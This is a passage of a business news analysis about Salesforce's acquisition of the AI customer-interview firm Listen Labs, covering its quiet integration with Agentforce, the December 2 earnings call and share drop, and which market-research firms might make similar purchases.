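Salesforce has said little about what it has done with Listen Labs since November 2. In September, Naimat, the president of AI Labs, said he looked forward to offering Listen Labs' abilities "through Salesforce" to companies and governments. By early December, Salesforce had not publicly said when it would connect the interviews to Agentforce or what information would pass between them.

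Benioff discussed Listen Labs' products on the December 2 earnings call, but MarketBeat's account of the call doesn't quote him on them or give any sales figures for them. Robin Washington, Salesforce's president and chief operating and financial officer, was much more specific about Fin, saying that Salesforce had deployed it on its own help site in 16 days and that it now handled all the traffic there. Salesforce had owned Fin for almost three months by then and Listen Labs for only one, so the difference may mean little.

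Salesforce's shares fell roughly 10% in after-hours trading that day, but not because of Listen Labs. The company forecast revenue of $12.14 billion to $12.29 billion for the current quarter. Analysts had expected $12.34 billion, about $125 million more than the middle of that range. At $30 million a year, Listen Labs would bring in about $7.5 million a quarter, too little to cause the shortfall or make up for it.

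### Other buyers

The purchase may lead to others. Metinko thinks Nielsen and Kantar could take an interest, and argues that customer research is especially open to disruption by AI because companies want to replace slow manual methods. No such deal had become public by early December.

The older firms have reasons to buy. They already have large clients and long experience of recruiting participants, and AI interviews threaten the work they charge most for. Unlike Salesforce, they also don't sell CRM software, so a company like Microsoft might feel safer testing an unannounced product with Kantar than with a Salesforce subsidiary.

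A research firm with its own participants and clients has less reason to pay a similar price, because it could build an AI interviewer, as academic teams have done, or license one. Outset and Keplar, two of the more obvious acquisition targets, would have to show that they offer something harder to copy.
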